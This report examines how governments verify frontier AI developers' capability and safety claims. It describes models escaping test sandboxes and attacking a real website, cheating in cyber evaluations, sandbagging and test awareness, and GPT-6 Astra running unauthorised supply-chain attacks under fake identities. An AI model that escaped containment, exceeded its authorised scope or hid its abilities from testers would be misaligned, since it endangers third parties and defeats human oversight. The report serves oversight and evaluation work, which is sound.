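| Prompts, answers and visible reasoning, with or without safeguards | Safety bypass | Theft by distillation, weaponisation, stolen credentials, access that outlasts the test | Time limits, logging, vetting of testers |
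| Further training or other changes to the model | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access that outlasts the test | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials | Isolated training environment |
| Internal test results | Accidental exposure | Clues for rebuilding the model, safety bypass, stolen credentials | Secure document handling, need-to-know access |
| Training data | Clues for rebuilding the model, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, stolen credentials | Need-to-know access, privacy techniques |
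| Reading the weights and internal activity | Theft, accidental exposure | Clues for rebuilding the model, safety bypass, weaponisation, stolen credentials | Secure hardware that does not allow copying |

### Hosting tests after the July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, models under test reached real systems outside their test environments in several incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of an environment with no direct internet access. At Irregular, one of OpenAI's outside testers, a configuration mistake had left the internet connected. OpenAI (2026) reports that one fictional target shared its name with a real website, which a model then attacked.

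Britain's institute had deliberately connected its models to the internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) therefore does not class what happened as an escape. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on July 28, three days after the unauthorised activity began, and contained it within about an hour. They relied on general security monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran.

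A stronger sandbox might have stopped the models in the Hugging Face case, and a check of the settings would probably have caught Irregular's mistake. Neither would have helped AISI, which had chosen to allow internet access and had not told the agents how they could use it. AISI now requires a positive reason for connecting a test to the internet and is introducing live monitoring.

Developers have also become stricter about who runs these tests and how. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These practices, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), include isolating the test environment by default and checking the isolation before each evaluation. Testers are also asked to have the model itself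 try to break out beforehand, without internet access and under close human supervision.

Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the task instructions instead of "You do not have internet access". A model told that it has no access may treat any website it reaches as part of the simulation. During the test, a monitor given the permitted targets should end the run if the model goes beyond them.

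Some of these precautions also make the results more reliable. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for forbidden ways round it. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task within the rules. Failure on an impossible task is also no evidence that a model lacks a capability.

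But a safer test can be less realistic. Real attackers have internet access, so a model tested without it may look weaker than it is. Testers can reduce this problem by copying the tools the model is likely to need into the environment beforehand. They also need a rule for scoring runs that the monitor stops. If they count those runs as failures, a model that constantly tries to exceed the test's limits could get a reassuringly low score.

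### Why one success is enough and fifty failures are not

A claim that a model has a dangerous capability (a rule-in claim) is easy to verify. If a developer reports that its model broke into a simulated network, government testers need to see this happen only once under conditions they control. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a demonstrated success as a lower bound, since the model can do at least that much. The model may not be able to break into a different network.

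The success must also be genuine. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a file someone left behind has not shown that it can break into a system. Testers should read the record of a successful run before accepting it. If the success is genuine, they do not need another 50 successful runs.

A rule-out claim is much harder to check because the model might have succeeded on the next attempt. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 50 failures, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate at which a run of 50 failures would still happen 5% of the time:

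(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

Fifty failures are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit.

A 6% success rate would be alarming for a serious cyberattack, and even 1% could be. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would usually get through a 50-attempt test without a single success:

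0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

That is a 61% chance of a clean result for a model that has the capability. An attacker with the same model need not stop at 50. Over 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

To rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence, testers would need 299 attempts, all of them failures. For a rate of 0.1%, they would need almost 3,000. No number of failures brings the upper limit on the success rate down to zero, so a useful claim to have ruled out a capability has to state a rate, such as "below 1% per attempt on these tasks".

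The assumption of independence is often wrong. Every attempt may use the same prompt and the same tools, and a single fault can make them all fail. Imagine a model that would normally succeed 10% of the time, tested in a set-up that has a 5% chance of containing a fault that makes success impossible. The chance of 50 failures is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9^50 ≈ 0.055

The fault accounts for about nine in ten of these misleading results. Running 5,000 attempts instead of 50 would barely help, because the 5% chance of a fault would remain. The testers would do better to build a second set-up with different tools, or to include an easier task that they know the model can do. If the model fails the easier task too, something is probably wrong with the test.

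### How much computing power the test allows

Models that work as agents often do better when they can spend longer on a task. Testers usually limit how long a model works by capping the number of tokens it can read and write. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI with Irregular, found that testers needed large token budgets to understand what recent models could do.

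In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* went further by testing models at a range of token budgets. About 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. On one simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, no model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. An official who saw only the low-budget result would think that a job taking a person a full working day was well beyond the models.

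Small token budgets also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A government comparing two generations of models at the same small budget could therefore underestimate both the newer model and its lead over the older one.

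The effect also appears in software engineering tests, where raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On a set of health questions, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. A larger budget may therefore add less to a written biology exam than to a cyber test.

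If the score is still rising when the testers stop, AISI treats it as a lower bound. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) similarly suggests that a plain score is fine if it barely changes with spending, but that otherwise the measure should account for spending. For a rule-out claim, the testers should ideally keep raising the budget until the results level off.

They will often have to choose between longer attempts and more of them. Suppose they can afford 300 million tokens for one task. They could make 300 attempts of 1 million tokens each, and if all of them failed, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 1%. But if the task needs 30 million tokens, none of those attempts could have succeeded. With 50 million tokens each, they could make only six attempts, and six failures would allow a true success rate of up to 39%:

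1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

To get both the longer attempts and the lower limit, they would need 300 × 50 million = 15 billion tokens for that one task. This is a good reason to agree in advance who pays for the computing. It is also a reason to run the long attempts first, since one success would make the remaining attempts unnecessary.

### Weak elicitation and short deadlines

Even a generous budget is wasted if the testers use poor prompts or tools. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU. It warns that weak elicitation can lead testers to seriously misestimate what a model can do. The usual error is to underestimate a model by testing it on its default settings, but testers can also tune the set-up so closely to particular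 tasks that the score would not carry over to others.

The network recommends scoring every model's answers the same way. If the aim is to find the most each model can do, the prompts need not be identical, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Testers should record every change they make, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A developer that disagrees with the findings can then point to the step it thinks was wrong.

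Developers will have worked with a model for months before a government tester sees it, so they should share their best prompts and tools. For example, a tester without the software that let Astra direct up to 64 subordinate agents would have been testing a weaker system than OpenAI did. But testers should also try their own methods, or they may repeat the developer's oversights.

Testers cannot tell from success rates alone whether poor elicitation caused a model's failure. AISI increasingly reads transcripts of its tests too, partly because software bugs can stop a model from completing a task it could otherwise do. Reading transcripts takes time, which outside testers often lack. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but external testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

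Charnock and colleagues point out that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build tools for a particular model or rerun tests that went wrong. Testers can still find obvious problems in that time, so a short test may be enough to establish that a model is dangerous, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a model is safe. The US framework's maximum of 30 days contains 20 to 22 weekdays, so a developer would have to offer nearly the whole period to match the European standard.

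### When the released model is not the one tested

A longer test increases the chance that the model will change before release. The developer may train it further, adjust its safeguards or connect it to new tools, any of which could make the results outdated. Testers who start early therefore need a way to decide whether the finished model is similar enough to the one they tested.

The developer can record a cryptographic hash of the tested model, a short code computed from its files that changes if the files change. Matching codes show that two sets of weights are identical, but testers cannot compute the code themselves without access to the files. The code also does not reflect new tools or filters outside the model. If the finished version has a different code, the testers can repeat a sample of their hardest tasks on it. They should include tasks that the earlier version almost completed,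 because a small improvement would show up there first.

The agreement also needs to cover what happens after release. A new tool or a large update could give a model abilities it did not have in the original test. Without such terms, a government that approved of one version might learn about the next from the news.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a serious problem for rule-out claims. If the model sandbags consistently, all the attempts fail for the same reason, and the calculation that assumes independent attempts is invalid. Sandbagging does not weaken a rule-in claim in the same way, because a model cannot fake a real break-in by performing badly.

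Hiding a test from a capable model is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite initial countermeasures, an agent inside one of its isolated environments had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of a person running the system, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. The agent had more than enough information to work out that it was being studied, though it was not necessarily underperforming.

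A model that recognizes it is being tested can also look better behaved than it is. In 2025 Apollo Research said that one model's low rate of deception might partly reflect its awareness of the test. This problem affects claims about what a model tends to do more than claims about what it can do. A government should keep the two kinds of claim separate, because a model might hack well when asked but never do so without being asked.

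In December 2025 AISI published the results of an auditing game that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. In an auditing game, one team prepares models that may be hiding abilities and another tries to identify which ones are. Such exercises are useful because the organisers know which models are hiding abilities, which nobody knows about a new commercial model.

Deeper access gives testers more ways to find abilities that a model is not showing. If they can read the model's reasoning, they may see it discussing the test, although a model could recognise a test without writing that down. Training the model further on similar tasks may bring out a hidden ability. Testers can also ask for versions from different stages of training. If the model's general programming kept improving while its hacking suddenly got worse, they would have good reason to investigate, though the developer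 might have trained it to refuse hacking tasks.

### What the agreement should specify

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates three purposes of outside assessment: confirming a developer's claims, testing them with independent methods, and adding expertise that the developer lacks. Extra expertise is valuable, especially on weapons, but it may answer a different question from the one the developer addressed. An official then has a second opinion on the model. For the result to count as verification, the test must be capable of showing that the developer's claim is wrong. An agreement should therefore specify:

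- **The claim.** It should include the task, the safeguards in place and the success rate, for example "without filters or trained refusals, the model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts on these networks".
- **The model.** The developer should identify the exact version, list the safeguards it has removed and report later changes. The agreement should define which changes require a new test.
- **The access.** It is better to list raw reasoning, further training or weights individually than to promise "appropriate access".
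- **The developer's evidence.** Testers need the full reports and transcripts behind the claim, including runs that gave a different result.
- **The tasks.** The testers should choose at least some that the developer has not seen, and confirm that every task has a solution.
- **The number of attempts and the budget.** The agreement should set both, say who pays, and let testers raise the budget if scores are still improving.
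- **Elicitation.** The developer should supply its best prompts and tools, and the testers should be free to change them and keep a record of each change.
- **The time.** Twenty business days is a sensible minimum for a rule-out claim, and days lost to broken access should not count.
- **The hosting.** Both sides need to know who runs the environment, whether it has internet access, who monitors it and who can stop a run. They should agree how to count stopped runs and how quickly to report an incident.
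- **Security.** Accounts should expire automatically, and each side should know which files the other may keep and when it must delete them.
- **The findings.** The testers should decide what they conclude, and record enough for others to judge the test's limits and, where feasible, repeat it, as ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department, recommends.

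## Comparing government results with developers' own claims

Since 2024, government testers have published results on enough named models for outsiders to compare some of the results with developers' claims. The results usually agree with the claims. Often, though, the developer had said its model was dangerous, and the testers then saw it do something dangerous. Claims of this kind are the easiest to confirm. Testers have published less on claims that a model lacks an ability or that its safeguards work, but they have found problems with those claims more often.

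### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes began by jointly testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI published the Sonnet results on November 19, 2024, four weeks after the model went on sale, and the o1 results on December 18, about two weeks after o1 did. Outsiders therefore could not use either report to judge a model before its release.

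OpenAI had rated o1 a low cyber risk under its framework at the time. The American testers gave the model 40 public hacking exercises, and it solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they tried. This was good evidence that o1 was better at hacking than earlier models, but poor evidence about whether the "low" rating was right, because nobody had worked out what score on those exercises would have put o1 over OpenAI's threshold.

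### Weaknesses in safeguards, 2025

In 2025 the two bodies published more about whether safeguards work. Companies rarely make testable claims about this, but when they sell a product with safeguards, they imply that those safeguards work reasonably well.

CAISI, as the US center was then called, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's testers built a trial attack that succeeded about half the time. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day after they were reported.

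AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer. It started in May with the safeguards against biological misuse and covered ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. OpenAI gave the testers non-public resources and specially configured versions of its systems. The two teams met about once a week and worked in cycles of testing and repair.

Repeated testing is more informative than a single attack because testers can check whether a repair works. A repair made in one day may fix only the reported flaw. But AISI's special access helped it find failures that an outside attacker would have found harder to reproduce, so its findings may overstate what ordinary criminals could have done.

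Anthropic described similar work with both governments in September 2025. The work uncovered weaknesses, including a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request. Anthropic responded by redesigning part of its safeguards, which should also protect against related attacks.

AISI later summarised its experience across many companies in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but safeguards had also improved a great deal. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. So developers may well be right when they say they have made misuse much harder, but any claim to have prevented it is probably wrong.

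### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and held it back from general release because of its hacking skills. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* broadly supports Anthropic's description. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which required breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's test of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

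AISI drew a narrower conclusion than Anthropic had. It judged the model at least capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access to the network. The simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. AISI's tests confirmed that the model was unusually capable. They could not settle whether it was too dangerous to sell, because that judgement also depends on the world's defences.

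Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. AISI warned readers not to take much reassurance from this, because the model got stuck on the ordinary computer network and was never really tested on the industrial equipment. Each attempt was also limited to 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

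AISI's tests of a newer version of Anthropic's model justified the warning. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and raised the model's score on The Last Ones from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that no model had previously completed both.

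The Cooling Tower result is more important because a single success was enough to overturn the earlier failure. The improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck. If the two versions' 9 successes in 20 attempts had been split between them at random, the newer version would have had at least 6 of them about 18% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well as the original Mythos Preview. According to gentic.news, it succeeded on 71.4% of AISI's expert exercises, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. AISI also found a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards.

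These figures differ slightly from others for the same models. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert exercises in AISI's April report, and GPT-5.5 had three successes on The Last Ones in the later account of the newer Mythos version. AISI may have changed its exercises or run more attempts. Either way, an official should not base a decision on a gap of a few percentage points between two companies' models, especially if the numbers come from different reports.

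### The December report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's claim about Astra was unusually specific. A model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. In September, OpenAI supported its rating mainly with Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system, which are more relevant to the first of these abilities.

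AISI's December report is relevant to the second. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier networks contained a weak route for the model to find, but the designers deliberately left none in Zero Energy, according to the abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

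GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

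Twelve successes out of 12 do not establish that the model would always succeed, but they do rule out a low success rate. The 95% lower limit is the rate at which 12 successes in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

p^12 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore probably succeed in at least 78% of attempts on this network under the same conditions. AISI also reported that both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its simulated networks before.

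The conditions were easier than in a real attack. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI also made a setup error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. The models still had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

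AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and believes the models can probably do more. That is reasonable for a similar network, since more time or better prompts could only help, but not for a network with an alert security team. Irregular, the company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra succeeded on all of its simulated network attacks but on only 52% of its exercises in evading detection, almost the same as the 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). A human defender might therefore have stopped at least some of the runs that succeeded on Zero Energy.

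AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, particularly on the second condition. The setup error weakens that support a little, because an attack that starts from a foothold is not quite end-to-end. But OpenAI's rating needs only one of the two conditions, and the company already had its own evidence for the first. AISI did not repeat OpenAI's attacks on the browser and operating system, so the two organisations reached the same rating through different tests. This is probably better than repeating one test, because a fault in OpenAI's setup would not have affected AISI's.

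Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target in September. This result and AISI's finding could easily both be right, even if they seem to conflict, because Irregular's hardest challenges involved real software and hardware, while the models AISI tested attacked a simulated company from inside.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released with the model, is dated November 17, so AISI had access before release. These dates are firmer evidence of early access than the Telegraph's October story that AISI had regained it for OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since September 3 when AISI published its results for both models.

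Four days is far short of the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate, but it was enough here. Twelve runs of about 15 hours would take more than a week if AISI did them one after another:

12 × 15.4 ≈ 185 hours

AISI must have run several tests at once. It finished only four days before the release, which would have left little time to find out why if the model had failed. A surprising result would also have forced OpenAI to decide quickly whether to postpone the release. The public saw the findings two weeks after the release.

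### Does Astra stay within its limits?

The clearest disagreement between a government and a developer is over how Astra behaves. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the most likely to act as its developers and users intended, and claimed that it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's decoy tests, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems, whereas Sol often did. In OpenAI's simulations of more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious warnings as Sol.

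On September 28, AISI published a different result. In its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects. Astra touched no real systems, but an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had done something very similar for real when AISI tested it in July.

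Chance can't plausibly explain a difference between 0% and 29.2%. If Astra had misbehaved in OpenAI's decoy tests as often as it did in AISI's simulations, the probability of seeing no attempt in even 20 tests would have been about one in a thousand:

(1 − 0.292)^20 ≈ 0.001

The tests must have measured different things. OpenAI based its decoys on the Hugging Face incident and had tightened its alignment training after that incident. A possible explanation for both results, though only a guess, is that Astra learned to leave alone the kind of target involved in the incident but not other people's systems in general.

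OpenAI had already qualified its claim on September 9, when it revised the system card to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" (OpenAI). AISI's finding fits that caveat well but is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's headline claim. Like OpenAI, AISI compared Astra with earlier OpenAI models, and Astra was worse in AISI's setting.

In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article for the security company Socket, Gooding also contrasts OpenAI's claims with independent tests in which Astra exceeded its scope. The disagreement matters because customers might reasonably have given Astra more freedom after reading that it respects limits. They had OpenAI's account for 25 days before AISI published its own.

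### Claims that a capability is missing

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol at the High cyber level, one step below Critical, implying that Sol lacked the abilities OpenAI later found in Astra (OpenAI). AISI's December report gives this claim some support, because Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Sol is still a capable model, with an average success rate of 94% on the simulated network attacks run by Irregular.

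But Sol's failure does not prove that it lacks the ability, and AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI included Sol mainly as a comparison for the two Astra models. Sol had been available since July, so the test also came too late to inform its release. In November 2024, AISI had published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber abilities. A developer that wanted a government to check such a claim could use the template to set out exactly what the testers should try to disprove.

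Biology is a more important example. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra scored below the company's indicative thresholds for Critical biological capability. In one test, the model had to predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. Astra scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600 and almost the same as Sol's 0.529. In another, it had to predict which animal proteins would let newly found bat coronaviruses enter cells. Its best score was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI also ran these tests on a version with reduced safeguards, so refusals are less likely to explain the low scores.

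The weaker part of the claim is OpenAI's choice of thresholds. It calls them preliminary and admits that most were difficult to set, and it based several partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If it had chosen a threshold of 0.5 for the virus assembly test, Astra would have passed. One pass would not have made the model Critical, but it would have weakened the overall claim.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before release. Astra scored 57.8% on a test of virology knowledge, the highest score SecureBio had recorded, but did no better than Sol on two other tests. Astra was also better than Sol at rebuilding biological AI tools from published papers. The reduced-safeguard version of Astra reached 83% of the tools' published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. These results do not contradict OpenAI, because SecureBio was not testing the Critical threshold,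 but they suggest that Astra's biological abilities are still improving in some areas.

The US center could check OpenAI's claim in a classified setting, but the result would probably have to stay secret. OpenAI's own testing is therefore still the public's best evidence that Astra's biology capabilities are below the Critical level.

### How often governments and developers agreed

| Model or product | Developer's claim | Government finding | Did they agree? | Main public source |
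|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), 2024 | Existing safeguards are sufficient | Compared it with earlier models | Not directly tested | Governments |
| o1, 2024 | Low cyber risk | Solved 45% of hacking exercises | Not directly tested | Governments |
| ChatGPT Agent, security, 2025 | Protections work (implied) | Trial attack worked about half the time | No | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biological safeguards, 2025 | Protections work (implied) | Found weaknesses over several rounds | No | OpenAI |
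| Claude models, safeguards, 2025 | Protections work (implied) | Found a universal jailbreak | No | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Exceptional hacking ability | First to finish a simulated network attack | Yes | AISI |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | High cyber capability | Second to finish that attack | Yes | AISI |
| GPT-5.5, safeguards, 2026 | Protections work (implied) | Found a weakness | No | AISI |
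| Claude Fable 5, safeguards, 2026 | Very strong protections | CAISI's researchers reportedly agreed | Yes | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, behaviour, 2026 | Stays within its authorised scope | Unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulations | No | AISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Below Critical for cyber | Failed every attempt at Zero Energy | Yes, weakly | AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Critical for cyber | Solved Zero Energy in 11 of 11 completed runs | Yes | AISI |
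| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | Critical for cyber | Solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs | Yes | AISI |

Testers confirmed all four claims that a capability was present. In seven other claims, developers reported the absence of a capability, an undesirable behaviour or a way round the safeguards. Testers found problems with five of those seven. Only one of the seven, the rating of GPT-5.6 Sol, was about a missing capability.

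Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the five disagreements are not equally serious. Anyone who attacks safeguards for long enough will probably find a weakness, and OpenAI never promised that ChatGPT Agent had none. Still, officials should be more willing to believe a developer that says its model is dangerous than one that says its model is safe. Developers also have less reason to exaggerate a danger that could delay their product, although a reputation for building powerful models attracts customers.

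The public knows about four of the 13 cases mainly from the developer. All four concern safeguards, and one is the favourable verdict on Fable 5.

### Why the published cases may mislead

In May 2026, NIST announced that the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it gave no results. US publication has since halted, so the public knows the outcome of only a small share of government tests. The missing results matter more because the known cases are not a random sample. Developers help decide which models governments can test and which findings appear in a system card or announcement.

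Suppose a government has completed 40 tests for several companies. It agreed with the developer in 30 of them and disagreed in 10, so the true rate of agreement is 75%. The companies mention half of the agreements but only one of the disagreements. The public then sees 15 agreements and one disagreement:

15 ÷ 16 ≈ 94%

Even if every company reported its results truthfully, a selection effect would still give readers far too much confidence in developers' claims.

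OpenAI chose to publicise flaws that CAISI had found in its product, which it could do comfortably because it had already fixed them. A company has good reason to keep quiet about an unfixed flaw, since attackers could use the information. The public record of safeguard tests therefore probably overrepresents flaws that were quick to fix.

Developers also influence the results by choosing what to submit. If a company submits a model for cyber tests after declaring it dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, the government's results are likely to agree with the company's claim. The company could decline to submit the same model for tests of a claim it is less sure about. But a missing test is only weak evidence of a bad result. For example, AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch, but this is more likely because the White House asked to go first than because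 Anthropic wanted to hide something.

Governments can avoid this problem with open-weight models, which they can test without the developer's permission. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of a third, Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American closed models.

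The developers of these models could not stop a government from publishing an unwelcome result. But governments have their own preferences about what to publish, and NIST lists understanding international AI competition among the purposes of the US agreements. An American agency may be more willing to announce that a Chinese model is behind than that an American one has a serious flaw.

AISI has published unwelcome findings about companies whose cooperation it needs, and its report on Astra's supply-chain attacks is the best example. A finding that appears only in a developer's system card deserves more caution. An official who relies on such a finding should ask the agency, rather than the company, what else the agency tested and found.

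## Acting on the results: release decisions and changes to safety frameworks

After CAISI or UK AISI tests an unreleased model, the company decides what to do about the results. Neither body can stop a release. The US government has other powers, which it used in June to restrict Anthropic's models, but different officials hold them. Those officials can act without a bad test result and are not required to respond to one.

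### What a company must do with an unwelcome finding

The main frameworks leave release decisions to the companies. At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject with oversight from a board committee. None of these frameworks gives a government a veto, and none appears to specify what must happen if a government's result differs from the company's.

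The frameworks still affect which findings have consequences. If AISI had shown that GPT-5.6 Sol could do what OpenAI's Critical level describes, OpenAI could hardly have kept Sol's lower rating without abandoning its own published definition. A finding that matches no threshold has much less effect. For example, OpenAI's framework has no category for a tendency to exceed instructions. AISI's finding about Astra's unauthorised supply-chain attacks therefore could not by itself change the model's rating, and Astra stayed on sale.

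Companies seem to act fastest on flaws in safeguards, such as those that government testers found in ChatGPT Agent and the Claude models in 2025. These findings are specific, and a company can often address them without delaying a launch. There is no well-documented case of a company postponing a launch because of a government test alone. This may have happened without becoming public, since a company would have little reason to announce it.

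A framework could specify in advance how to handle disagreements between company and government test results. For example, a company could promise that if a government's result would put a model over a threshold, it will apply the stricter safeguards until the two sides have compared their tests. However, a faulty government test would then delay a harmless product. A time limit of perhaps ten working days would shorten that delay, and the company could be required to publish its reasons for going ahead once the limit passed.

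### Who received the Mythos models

In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company expected other models to gain the same hacking ability before long and wanted to give defenders a head start, according to its analysis *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). AISI's tests later supported Anthropic's description of the model, but no public evidence suggests that the tests caused the restriction.

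The US government had a larger role in the limited release of Mythos 5 in June, because it approved a list of organisations that would have access. Officials were judging the recipients, which they could have done without testing the model.

Government testing probably affected who received Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations in September. Stan reported that the White House wanted to test new models before foreign partners received them. If this was the reason for the restriction, the government's wish to test the model determined who got access first. Nobody has published a test result that determined this order.

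Outsiders therefore have trouble telling a cautious decision from one that the government forced on the company. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that in other cases circumstances dictate its choice in ways that are not obvious. The decision on Mythos 5.1 could easily belong to the last group, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if free to choose.

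### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced three further restrictions in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful).

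Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Models already on sale remain available.

In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says Anthropic delayed its next model because it wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Government testing of that model cannot have caused the delay, because the model does not exist yet. Test results from earlier models might have contributed, but Amodei does not give them as a reason.

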